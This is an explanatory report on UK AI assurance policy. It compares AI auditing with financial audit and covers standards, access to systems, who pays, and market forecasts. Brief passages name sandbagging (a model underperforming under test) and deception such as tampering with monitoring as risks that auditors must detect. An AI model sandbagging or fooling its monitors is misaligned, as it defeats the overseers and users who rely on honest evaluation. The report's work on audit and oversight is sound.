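# Financial audit as a model for AI assurance in UK policy, and the place of the accountancy profession

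## What did the 2021 roadmap borrow from financial audit?

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and communicating the result to those who rely on it. They might include an employer who buys software to sift job applications, an applicant whose CV goes through it, and a regulator who enforces equality law. Few of them could evaluate the system themselves. In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body within the UK government, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, a plan for a market of firms that would do the checking. It came out in a short version for decision makers and an extended version with more of the research. The roadmap took ideas from several other industries, and borrowed the structure of an individual check from accountancy.

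CDEI dates from 2018. In February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A year later DSIT dispersed the unit's staff, and the work on assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Claire Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* (2026) that a new prime minister was abolishing DSIT as well. AI strategy now sits in the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*.

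Four other organisations matter to what follows. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) is a professional body that qualifies individual accountants and accredits audit firms. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and sets the UK's auditing standards. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is a professional body for computing. Bodies like ICAEW and BCS can confer chartered status, a title for individuals who meet their standards of qualification and conduct. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits organisations that certify, test or inspect, such as a laboratory that tests buildings for asbestos. Accreditation recognises that these organisations are competent to do their work, whereas certification is an independent body's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. CDEI called accreditation "checking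 the checkers".

### What an auditor does

A company's directors prepare its financial statements, and its shareholders have to decide how far to believe them. The directors have reasons to make the figures look better than they are, and the shareholders cannot go through the books themselves. In a financial audit, an independent accountant gathers evidence about the statements and checks them against a published accounting framework, such as International Financial Reporting Standards. The auditor then publishes an opinion on whether the statements are free from material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect a reader's decisions.

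The auditor has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, but the opinion does not guarantee that the financial statements are correct. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, observes in its 2021 handbook that accountants can measure few items in financial statements with certainty. Many rest on estimates.

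Financial audit is one kind of assurance engagement, the accountants' term for work in which a practitioner tests something against set criteria and reports a conclusion to its users. The IAASB's International Framework for Assurance Engagements applies to all such work, and ICAEW's *International framework* lists audits of financial statements alongside reviews and other kinds of assurance. An accountant can also give assurance on a statement of greenhouse gas emissions or on the controls around an IT system. CDEI therefore borrowed from a general scheme that accountants had already applied well beyond company accounts.

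### Trust, trustworthiness and two problems

CDEI began by distinguishing trustworthiness, which is whether something deserves trust, from trust, which is whether people actually give it. People may rely on a system that does not deserve their trust and be harmed when it fails, which CDEI called misplaced trust. They may also refuse a system that would have served them well, and lose the benefit. CDEI called it justified trust when people trust a system that deserves it, and made this the purpose of assurance.

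A footnote in the short roadmap credits the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures. In a passage included in *Assurance ecosystem*, an online guide to ethical assurance, O'Neill argues that a society in which people can place trust needs ways to "actively check one another's claims", but concedes that this is "pretty hard for many of us". The argument connects to assurance because paying a specialist to check claims is one answer to that difficulty.

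CDEI divided the specialist's task into two problems. The information problem is to evaluate, reliably and consistently, whether a given system deserves trust. The communication problem is to get the evidence to the people who must decide, at a level of detail they can follow. Financial audit already addresses the first through the accounting framework and rules on evidence, and the second through a published opinion.

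On this reasoning, a damning report on a bad system is a success because it leads people to withhold undeserved trust. The government's publicity instead emphasised adoption. CDEI's press release of 8 December 2021, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, presented assurance as a way to "drive a step change in adoption". Justified trust and wider adoption are compatible only to the extent that the systems on sale are good, or that critical reports push developers to improve them.

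CDEI wanted developers to test their own products, but it doubted that buyers would trust a test run by someone with a commercial interest in the outcome. It therefore emphasised third-party assurance, in which the assurer neither built nor uses the system.

### The five elements

CDEI wrote that the requirements for a sound check are "most clearly laid out in the accounting profession", and it listed five: a three-party relationship, an agreed and appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. The same five appear in the IAASB's Framework. CDEI's wording on subject matter is almost identical to that in ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guidance page for accountants that refers readers to the Framework.

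The three parties are the responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination; the practitioner, who examines it; and the intended users, who rely on the report. Under the IAASB's rules, the responsible party may be one of the users but never the only one. ICAEW's *Structuring assurance engagements* describes some engagements that the responsible party commissions to reassure its customers and others that the customers commission themselves. ICAEW also says the practitioner needs a reasonably definable group of users, such as investors, because otherwise there is no way to judge which criteria would suit them. This matters for AI because CDEI's table of users runs from the executive who must decide whether to deploy a system to the citizen who needs to know enough about it to exercise legal rights, and they are unlikely to want the same report.

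A subject matter is appropriate if the practitioner can identify it and measure it consistently. The IAASB accepts a wide range, including a factory's capacity and a company's compliance with the law. An AI system as a whole is probably too loosely defined to meet this test, but its error rate on a defined set of cases would meet it, as would its owner's process for monitoring it.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the practitioner measures the subject matter. For company accounts, the accounting framework already provides them. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Without suitable criteria, the IAASB warns, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation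 and misunderstanding". It gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by counting the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by counting repeat purchases within three months. The two measures could give opposite results. Fairness in AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers have proposed many ways to define and measure it.

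Evidence must be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). The practitioner decides which procedures to carry out and must do more if something unexpected turns up, so the client cannot fix the tests in advance.

CDEI simplified the IAASB's fifth element, a written report that takes one of two forms. In a reasonable assurance engagement, such as an audit, the practitioner does enough work to state an opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and says only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. CDEI's list calls this element "conclusion" and does not distinguish between the two levels. This omission matters in a young market, because a buyer with two favourable reports would want to know how thoroughly each tester had checked.

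### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen job applicants. In one year 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 225 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The employer, an outside tester and the users of the report have agreed beforehand that the ratio must be at least 0.8. The five elements then apply much as they do to a set of company accounts.

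| Element | Company audit | Invented screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | Directors, auditor, shareholders | Employer, outside tester, applicants and regulator |
| Subject matter | The company's financial position and performance | The rates at which the tool selects men and women |
| Criteria | A published accounting framework | A ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Evidence | Ledgers, contracts, bank confirmations | Records of the tool's 2,000 decisions |
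| Conclusion | An opinion on the financial statements | The tool fails the minimum |

The tester can report that the tool failed and by how much. Because the tool selected 300 men, it needed to select 240 women to pass, 15 more than it did. Another competent tester with the same records would reach the same conclusion.

Without the agreed minimum, the ratio of 0.75 would still be correct, but it would not establish whether the tool passes. Readers could disagree about whether 0.75 is tolerable or scandalous. The result also depends on the choice of measure. The gap between the two rates is 7.5 percentage points, so the same tool with the same records would have passed if the parties had agreed on a maximum gap of 10 points instead of a minimum ratio.

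The tester needs what CDEI called a measurement standard and a performance standard. A measurement standard fixes how to calculate the figure, in this case by dividing one rate by the other to get 0.75. A performance standard sets the threshold, here 0.8. CDEI expected thresholds for AI to come only after agreement on measurements, and it doubted that any universal standard of fairness would ever emerge. It therefore advised standards bodies to settle on a smaller number of well-defined measures of bias first. Regulators and industry bodies could then say what was acceptable in a particular setting, and individual organisations could set limits for their suppliers.

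That explains why the extended roadmap described the AI "audits" already on sale in 2021 as "more like 'advisory' services". Firms were carrying them out without commonly accepted standards, so CDEI thought they were useful but depended heavily on the judgement of whoever did the work. Accountants separate advisory work from assurance more strictly. The IAASB excludes consulting from its Framework because the consultant and client agree the scope themselves and the work is generally for the client's benefit alone. It also has a separate category, agreed-upon procedures, for work in which the practitioner reports factual findings and draws no conclusion. The bare figure of 0.75 would belong in that category. A practitioner who follows the Framework must not present either kind of work as assurance and must avoid inappropriate use of the word "audit" in the report, so many of the AI audits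 sold at the time would have needed another name.

CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), a blog post from that April, pointed out that people in AI were using "audit" for two different activities. One comes from the checking of financial statements. The other, bias audit, comes from social science, where researchers send out equally qualified CVs under different names and compare the replies. Two days later, CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) put them in separate categories. Compliance assurance, which includes financial audit, compares a system with an existing standard and must be independent. Risk assurance asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what harm it might do, and an organisation can carry it out on itself. This category includes bias audit, impact assessment and red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. The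 two categories are close. For the screening tool, counting selections by sex is a bias audit, but comparing the counts with an agreed threshold makes it a compliance check. CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance, so its use depended heavily on whether such thresholds would be agreed.

### The rest of the plan and its other models

The five elements describe one engagement. For the market as a whole CDEI named six priority areas:

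- demand for assurance from the organisations that build, buy and use AI, which in 2021 came mostly from worry about reputation;
- a competitive market of providers, at that time small and fragmented;
- standards, above all for measurement and for the management of AI within organisations;
- professionalisation, which means giving an occupation shared training, ethics, qualifications and bodies that uphold them;
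- regulation with requirements specific enough for an assurer to test;
- independent research, with better access for outside researchers to companies' systems.

The roadmap's plans for standards and professionalisation most resemble financial audit, though CDEI warned that no existing model of a profession would transfer whole. The proposals on independent research follow cyber security, where companies give outsiders a recognised way to report flaws and sometimes pay them a bounty. CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), the post that launched the roadmap, listed financial audit alongside food safety, medical technology and aviation. The minister's foreword referred to "auditing or 'kitemarking'", the kitemark being a British sign of product quality and safety.

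These other fields supplied methods that audit lacks. Product safety contributed conformity assessment, the testing, inspection and certification of a product before it goes on sale. CDEI gave the example of a supermarket ready meal, which the shop and the customer can both rely on because farms and factories further up the supply chain have their own standards. An employer who buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool similarly depends on whoever chose the training data. Quality management contributed the process standard, which covers how an organisation runs its work but does not test the output. CDEI wanted a standard of this type for AI early on, and cited the first sustainability certificates as a precedent. Those certificates were based on farming practices because inspectors can observe a practice more easily than its effect on the environment.

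CDEI also based its economic argument on cyber security. It wanted the UK to have a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem" by December 2026, with established professional services firms working alongside start-ups. It thought the new industry might be worth several billion pounds if it grew as cyber security had. In 2019 cyber security firms employed 43,000 people full-time and added £3.7 billion to the economy, according to Computer Weekly's *UK cyber security sector worth more than £8bn*. *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for an industry modelled on both accounting and cyber security. It was written by staff at Holistic AI, a firm CDEI had used as an example of the new trade.

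The comparison with cyber security somewhat overstates the size of the assurance industry. In its press release, CDEI referred to a "£4 billion cyber assurance industry", but that figure covers cyber security as a whole, which ICAEW describes as including software, hardware, telecommunications and managed services. Most of that is protection rather than checking. The sector has grown a good deal since, to 69,600 full-time equivalents, according to DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). In the extended roadmap, CDEI cites a closer comparison, research for the Open Data Institute that counted 890 UK firms in data assurance, with 30,000 staff.

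## Does the comparison with financial audit hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for how testers plan and report on their work. It is weaker for the criteria they test against, and weakest for the legal powers and duties surrounding a company audit, because AI assurance has few equivalents.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made the same comparison as CDEI. Its *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, describes financial accounting as an "obvious referent" for AI assurance and focuses more on institutions than on individual audits. In the United States, a private board writes the accounting rules, a second board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the securities regulator oversees both. NTIA received public comments proposing a similar inspectorate for AI auditors and annual assessments of listed companies'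 controls over AI, attested by an auditor. PwC, an audit firm that could expect to sell such work, told NTIA that financial reporting was the "gold standard". It also called the system "a child of crisis", built after the crash of 1929 and strengthened after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

Barrance and colleagues objected in 2022 that accounting and cyber security were poor guides to something as complex and new as AI. Both industries were mature and narrower in range, while AI was changing so fast that new techniques might overtake the standards. Yet one of them, Emre Kazim, had looked for ways to audit algorithms as seriously as accountants audit finance while at University College London, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), and that work fed into CDEI's roadmap.

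### Criteria

Companies and auditors share accounting standards, though these leave room for judgement. CDEI thought that assessing an AI system's effects on society would always depend on individual judgement about which effects to count, how much harm to accept and who should reduce it. It added that a fair distribution of outcomes would differ between marketing and medicine.

CDEI warned assurers against certifying a system when no standard exists, claiming certainty about something that is only probable, and applying a single objective test to a subjective question. All of these can leave people more confident than the evidence justifies. Settled criteria would not remove the problem, because a performance test shows only whether a system meets its requirements, and CDEI noted that most software accidents come from requirements that were wrong.

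Someone also has to set the criteria. CDEI expected regulators to want specific, enforceable rules. It expected ministers to hesitate over writing them, because early rules might set standards too low and some questions of fairness might fall outside the state's proper role.

Standards bodies have since done part of what CDEI asked, starting with standards for how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies, roles, risk management and monitoring an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against 42001, including their auditors' skills and independence. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already issues 42001 certificates. In September 2025 UKAS was still piloting accreditation for the certifiers, according to the UK government's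 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

A 42001 certificate is evidence about an organisation's processes, but certification does not test how any particular system behaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contrasts it with an engagement that examines whether one system has kept to its mandate. The employer in the earlier worked example, whose screening tool fell short of the agreed ratio of 0.8, could hold a valid certificate and still use that tool, because 42001 sets no minimum ratio. The employer's monitoring should catch the shortfall, but a rejected applicant could not learn from the certificate whether it had.

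Readers may well expect more of the certificate than this. Two years before 42006 appeared, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warned that a gap opens if auditors can examine only a provider's internal controls while the public expects proof that the service is safe. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, said in the institute's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes assume 42006 covers every kind of AI audit, when it covers only audits against 42001.

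AI assurance has criteria for processes but still mostly lacks agreed thresholds for results. Standards for measuring bias and testing performance have appeared, but the UK government described many of them as new and not yet widely adopted. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. It also feared that certifying assurers' methods too early would imply a consensus that does not exist.

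### Method

Accountants already have an international standard for work of this kind, ISAE 3000, which puts the five elements into practice. It covers assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the consultation page for the current version, describes the standard as principles-based and suited to a broad range of subjects.

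Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner and client choose between reasonable and limited assurance. If the seller of a screening tool states that its selection ratio last year was at least 0.8, a reasonable assurance report could conclude that the statement is correct in all material respects. A limited assurance report could conclude only that nothing has come to light to suggest the statement is wrong. People often misunderstand the difference, according to ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), so a buyer could easily mistake a limited assurance report for a reasonable assurance one.

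Malta had used ISAE 3000 this way before CDEI published its roadmap. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a certification scheme in which the applicant gives the country's technology regulator a blueprint of its AI system. An independent auditor approved by the regulator then checks whether the code matches the blueprint and examines how the applicant runs the system. The auditor's team must include specialists in IT audit, cyber security and AI.

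The blueprint gives the Maltese auditor a definite statement to check, and many AI assurers have none. The FRC's UK text of ISAE 3000 distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner measures it. Its specific requirements are for attestation, and practitioners must adapt them for direct work. A company audit starts from accounts that the directors have prepared and are legally responsible for. CDEI observed that AI developers may argue that they only make a tool and that the buyer must use it properly, while buyers may reply that the developer must make it work. If neither will sign a precise statement, the assurer has to do the measuring, as the outside tester did in the worked example.

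*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an auditor could verify system cards as if they were financial statements. Developers of the most capable models already publish these documents, which describe a model's abilities and safety. So far, however, developers have rarely made claims specific enough to verify.

Accountants differ over how far their existing method will work for AI. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Mallowah says that ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI, but that it is open to debate whether it is sufficient and what further guidance or standards assurers need. Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who works on algorithm and AI assurance, sounded more confident at ICAEW's first AI Assurance Conference. He said that finance had taken more than 200 years to build its architecture, and that its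 users' needs were far better understood than those of AI assurance. But he thought the profession could reuse a huge amount of that architecture, including the rules on quality control, ethics, independence and conflicts of interest.

Both have a professional interest in the answer, but their views are compatible. ISAE 3000 governs how to conduct and report on an engagement, but further guidance would have to cover which measure of bias to use and how to test a chatbot.

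The method also comes with conditions that suit accountants best. According to *Assurance engagements*, a guidance page from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), users of ISAE 3000 should be subject to the profession's quality-control standard and code of ethics. A start-up staffed by data scientists would have to adopt those rules or equally demanding ones. A similar dispute has arisen over the assurance of company sustainability reports. Some respondents to a government consultation warned that a compulsory IAASB standard could exclude assurers who work to ISO standards, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Developing an oversight regime for assurance of sustainability-related financial disclosures* (2026).

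Timing is a further difficulty. Annual accounts cover a year that has ended, whereas a developer can change an AI system the day after it is tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion remains valid, review systems after major changes and monitor the faster-changing parts automatically. This partly answers Barrance and colleagues' complaint about speed, but it replaces an annual visit with something closer to permanent supervision.

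Brundage and colleagues also replace the accountants' two levels of assurance with four. The four levels are meant for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable systems, and would be excessive for most hiring software. But they show how much more an auditor must do to rule out deliberate deception.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months, mainly testing the system from outside | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
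| 2. Moderate | Several months, with internal records, staff interviews and a partial view of the model's workings | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training of models |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, including inspection of hardware | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

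In January 2026 they judged that only level 1 was achievable, that level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year, and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They estimated very loosely that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They concede that level 1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

Research on AI audits more generally has a similar weakness. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked independent auditors and systematic use of a standard. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. The review concluded that the work resembled evaluation more than formal audit. However, over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so the finding reflects the state of research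 more than the services on sale in the UK.

### Access to information

Under the Companies Act 2006, an auditor may inspect a company's books at any time and require its directors and employees to explain them. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading answer commits an offence. An AI assurer usually has only the access that the client agrees to by contract.

The UK government listed what an assurer may need:

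- the requirements that define what the system is for and where its limits lie;
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs;
- the algorithm used to generate the model, and the model's parameters;
- arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing the system after release;
- documents on how the organisation manages and governs it.

The amount of information an assurer needs depends on the service. A governance review may need only documents, while a technical audit may need full access to the system's inner workings. Clients withhold information because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery first or do not recognise the risks. Some do not know what an assurer needs and fear handing over too much. Others never stored the information in a usable form.

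A legal right of access would not solve all of this. CDEI pointed out that good privacy practice is to collect little personal data, but testing for unfair treatment may require more. Nobody can compare selection rates for men and women if the employer did not record applicants' sex. CDEI also noted that people who learn too much about how a system works can adjust their inputs to get the result they want.

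Brundage and colleagues found that frontier AI developers still decide how much outsiders may see. Most evaluators can only send a model inputs and study its outputs, often for a few weeks or less before release. Some have found that the provider had switched to a weaker version of the model without notice when its servers were busy, which is comparable to a client changing its ledgers halfway through a financial audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out these evaluations, so they have first-hand knowledge of the obstacles and would also benefit if these were removed.

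The UK government considered technical and voluntary remedies. The AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted secure enclaves with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, so that evaluators can examine a system without taking confidential information away. The government also considered transparency standards and guidelines on what clients should share. None of these gives evaluators an auditor's power to demand answers. Barrance and colleagues thought that openness would require either a legal mandate or a change of culture. Their example was HireVue, a seller of interview software, which published an explanation of its AI after a privacy group complained to a US regulator.

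### Who asks for the check, and who pays

Company law requires many companies to have an audit, but AI assurance in the UK is largely voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to commission it. CDEI foresaw "ethics washing", in which companies pay for checks on whatever would most improve their reputation and skip the rest. It also expected some organisations to offer explanations that reassure the public without being informative. A general legal duty would limit this, but CDEI recognised that governments, regulators and developers would disagree over how much innovation to give up for lower risk.

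Governments can require audits for a narrow class of AI system. Barrance and colleagues reported that New York City passed a law that makes employers commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 for each violation.

In September 2026 the UK government proposed to exempt more businesses from financial audit to cut reporting costs, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape* (2026). Small companies are generally exempt already. Umesh (2026) reports in *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms* that the change could extend the exemption to medium-sized companies with a turnover of up to £54 million. The consultation, which closed on 30 November, also asked whether voluntary assurance could sometimes replace the audit. In *UK Government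 issues long-awaited consultation on modernising corporate reporting*, ICAS, the Scottish accountancy institute, lists the exemption among the most significant proposals. If it goes ahead, some company accounts, like most AI systems, will be checked only if the company chooses.

Financial audit and AI assurance share a weakness in that the party under examination usually pays the examiner. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm good reason to keep its client happy. An AI evaluator also risks losing access to a developer's next model if the developer dislikes its report. Financial auditors face commercial pressure too, but compulsory audits, standard terms and a regulator offset some of it.

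Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, and *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests they could make independent evaluation a condition of cover. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such arrangements work and did not recommend one.

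### How good is the model itself?

CDEI acknowledged that mature assurance systems fail. Volkswagen programmed cars to display false emissions figures during tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to securities backed by risky mortgages, ignoring the chance that many of the loans would default together. CDEI regarded such failures as exceptions in a well-functioning system, but warned against a "set-and-forget" testing regime. AI evaluators have to look for a close parallel to the Volkswagen case called sandbagging, in which a model performs worse under test than it could.

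Brundage and colleagues judge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, citing Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. US inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes at the risk of missing larger problems. Many people still believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Anyone who copies the model for AI would have to say plainly whether the assurer is looking for deception, since that takes far more access and effort than looking for honest mistakes.

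The collapse of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company, in January 2018 did more than any other case to discredit audit in the UK. Its auditor, KPMG, had given its accounts a clean opinion less than a year earlier, and the FRC later fined KPMG £21 million over its work for the company. In December 2019 Sir Donald Brydon, who reviewed audit for the government, proposed making auditing a profession in its own right, with its own principles and qualifications, instead of a branch of accountancy. He thought auditors would increasingly need to examine more than financial statements, and that people with other expertise should be able to join them. Brydon's official review had therefore concluded that accountancy was too narrow a base even for the audit of companies, two years before CDEI presented accountancy as a model.

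Parliament never legislated for the new profession. Successive governments planned a narrower bill, which would have put the FRC on a full statutory footing and renamed it the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, but the government abandoned it in January 2026. The minister, Blair McDougall, gave three reasons in his *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (2026): some of the measures would raise costs for business, audit and its regulation had improved considerably since Carillion, and parliamentary time was short. He still intended to put the FRC on a statutory footing at some point.

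The claim of improvement has some support, though progress may have slowed. Dean Beale of the Centre for Public Interest Audit said the FRC's latest inspection findings pointed to "consolidation" rather than faster improvement (Umesh, 2026, *FRC’s latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*).

The government has adopted the idea of letting other professions assure sustainability reports, without creating a new profession. It asked the FRC to set up an interim public register of assurers by mid-2026, open to accountants and non-accountants who can show the necessary skills. The Department for Business and Trade reported that 74 of 99 respondents to the consultation supported opening the register to several professions. The five who disagreed pointed to countries that reserve the work for financial auditors. Registration is voluntary, and the most common complaint was that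 unregistered assurers could keep working without oversight.

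## What did the 2024 market report find?

CDEI had based its hopes for an AI assurance industry on the growth of cyber security. Three years later, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) measured the industry itself for the first time. It put the market at just over £1 billion a year and found that the companies that build AI were the largest group of suppliers.

DSIT drew on four pieces of research. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, estimated the market's size under a contract worth £159,725 that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts. DG Cities, another consultancy, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. It also interviewed 30 senior people who worked in connected and autonomous vehicles, financial services, or HR and recruitment. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public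 attitudes towards AI assurance* reports on focus groups in which 35 members of the public each attended two sessions a week apart. The focus groups can show how people reason about assurance, but they were too small to show how common those views are.

### The size of the market

Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and gross value added (GVA) of £1.01 billion. GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services used up in producing it, so it is smaller than turnover. In 2024, GVA across the UK AI sector was about half of revenue, according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. The press release for the market report, DSIT's *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* (2024), describes the firms only as "generating more than £1 billion", which a reader could easily mistake for sales.

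The 524 firms fall into four groups: 84 specialists whose core offering includes assurance, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters. The specialists are mostly small and account for £0.36 billion of the GVA. The count excludes charities, universities and research organisations because they do not sell commercial services. DSIT refers readers to an annex by Frontier for the detailed method.

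DSIT's main text gives no separate figure for accountancy or consulting firms. They fit best among the diversified firms, since AI assurance is a small part of what they sell. If they were counted there, they contribute little to the estimate, because specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people across the other 215 firms, an average of between two and three each. The largest accountancy firms have become more active since Frontier did its work. Deloitte, EY and PwC were all preparing to launch AI assurance services, according to City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools*.

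The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two different counts and does not reconcile them. The foreword refers to over 524 companies "operating in the market", but the introduction cites "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" and attributes that number to the same 2024 analysis. No combination of the four groups adds up to 161, so the smaller number cannot be the total with some groups, such as the developers, left out. The most likely explanation is that 524 covers every firm that sells in the UK and 161 only those based there. In that case, more than two-thirds of the suppliers are foreign, and the 84 specialists, all of which DSIT describes as UK-based, make up about half of the domestic industry.

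DSIT also inferred rapid growth from the number of specialist firms, because a government study of the AI sector in 2023 had found only 17. The number would have had to more than double every year to reach 84 by 2024. Some of the increase may be real, but a study looking for assurance firms would probably find more of them than a general study of AI companies.

### The forecasts for 2035

*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, estimates that the market's GVA could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it grows at a similar rate to the previous five years, "even if many of the current market barriers persist". The body of DSIT's report repeats this, but in the foreword Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken".

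Read strictly, the two statements are compatible, because present trends would bring the market to £6.53 billion and action would take it further. techUK (2024), the trade association for technology companies, lost this distinction on the day of publication. It wrote that the market could pass £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed", although the report forecast growth to about that level without further action.

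Ten months later the government published a figure almost three times as high.

| Where the forecast appears | GVA in 2035 | Condition | Implied growth per year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market report, body (November 2024) | £6.53 billion | Growth continues at about the rate of the last five years, with many barriers still in place | About 18% |
| Market report, foreword | Beyond £6.53 billion | Action is taken | More than 18% |
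| 2025 roadmap, foreword (September 2025) | Over £18.8 billion | Barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed | More than 30% |
| Minister's statement to Parliament, same day | As much as £18.8 billion | Barriers to widespread adoption are overcome | Up to 30% |

The growth rates come from compounding £1.01 billion over 11 years. The lower forecast of £6.53 billion implies annual growth of roughly 18%, since (6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.18. At that rate, the market would double about every four years, compared with a little over two and a half years at 30%.

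Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, signed the roadmap's foreword and made the statement recorded in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), so she presented £18.8 billion as a floor in one document and a ceiling in the other. The roadmap does not show how the figure was calculated. It keeps the same £1.01 billion for 2024, so the higher forecast does not reflect a larger measured market. The earlier forecast assumed continued growth in assurance, while some £12 billion of the £18.8 billion depends on much wider use of AI across the economy. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference that September, gives the £18.8 billion without any condition.

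The UK's entire AI sector had a GVA of £11.8 billion in 2024, but that figure had doubled in a year, so the higher forecast is not absurd. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that demand for it follows demand for AI. If so, growth of 18% a year might even prove too low. But wider use of AI won't necessarily lead to more paid checks while they remain voluntary. The lower forecast has the clearer basis, though five years is a short history for a new market. Neither forecast separates independent assurance from the assurance that developers supply, so they can't be used to estimate how large a business resembling financial audit might become.

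### What buyers and the public want

*AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) found that 86% of surveyed business leaders believed their organisation planned to keep using AI tools, but only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that they complied with UK regulations. The reasons included limited understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), of assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance more broadly (48%). Respondents in medicine and manufacturing were more comfortable than those in media, marketing and PR.

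DSIT treats these figures as evidence that ignorance is holding back demand. They do show that companies need help, but a company that does not know which rules apply to it probably needs advice before it needs an audit.

Familiarity with particular techniques varied widely:

| Technique | Respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
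| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards (short documents describing a model) | 37% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

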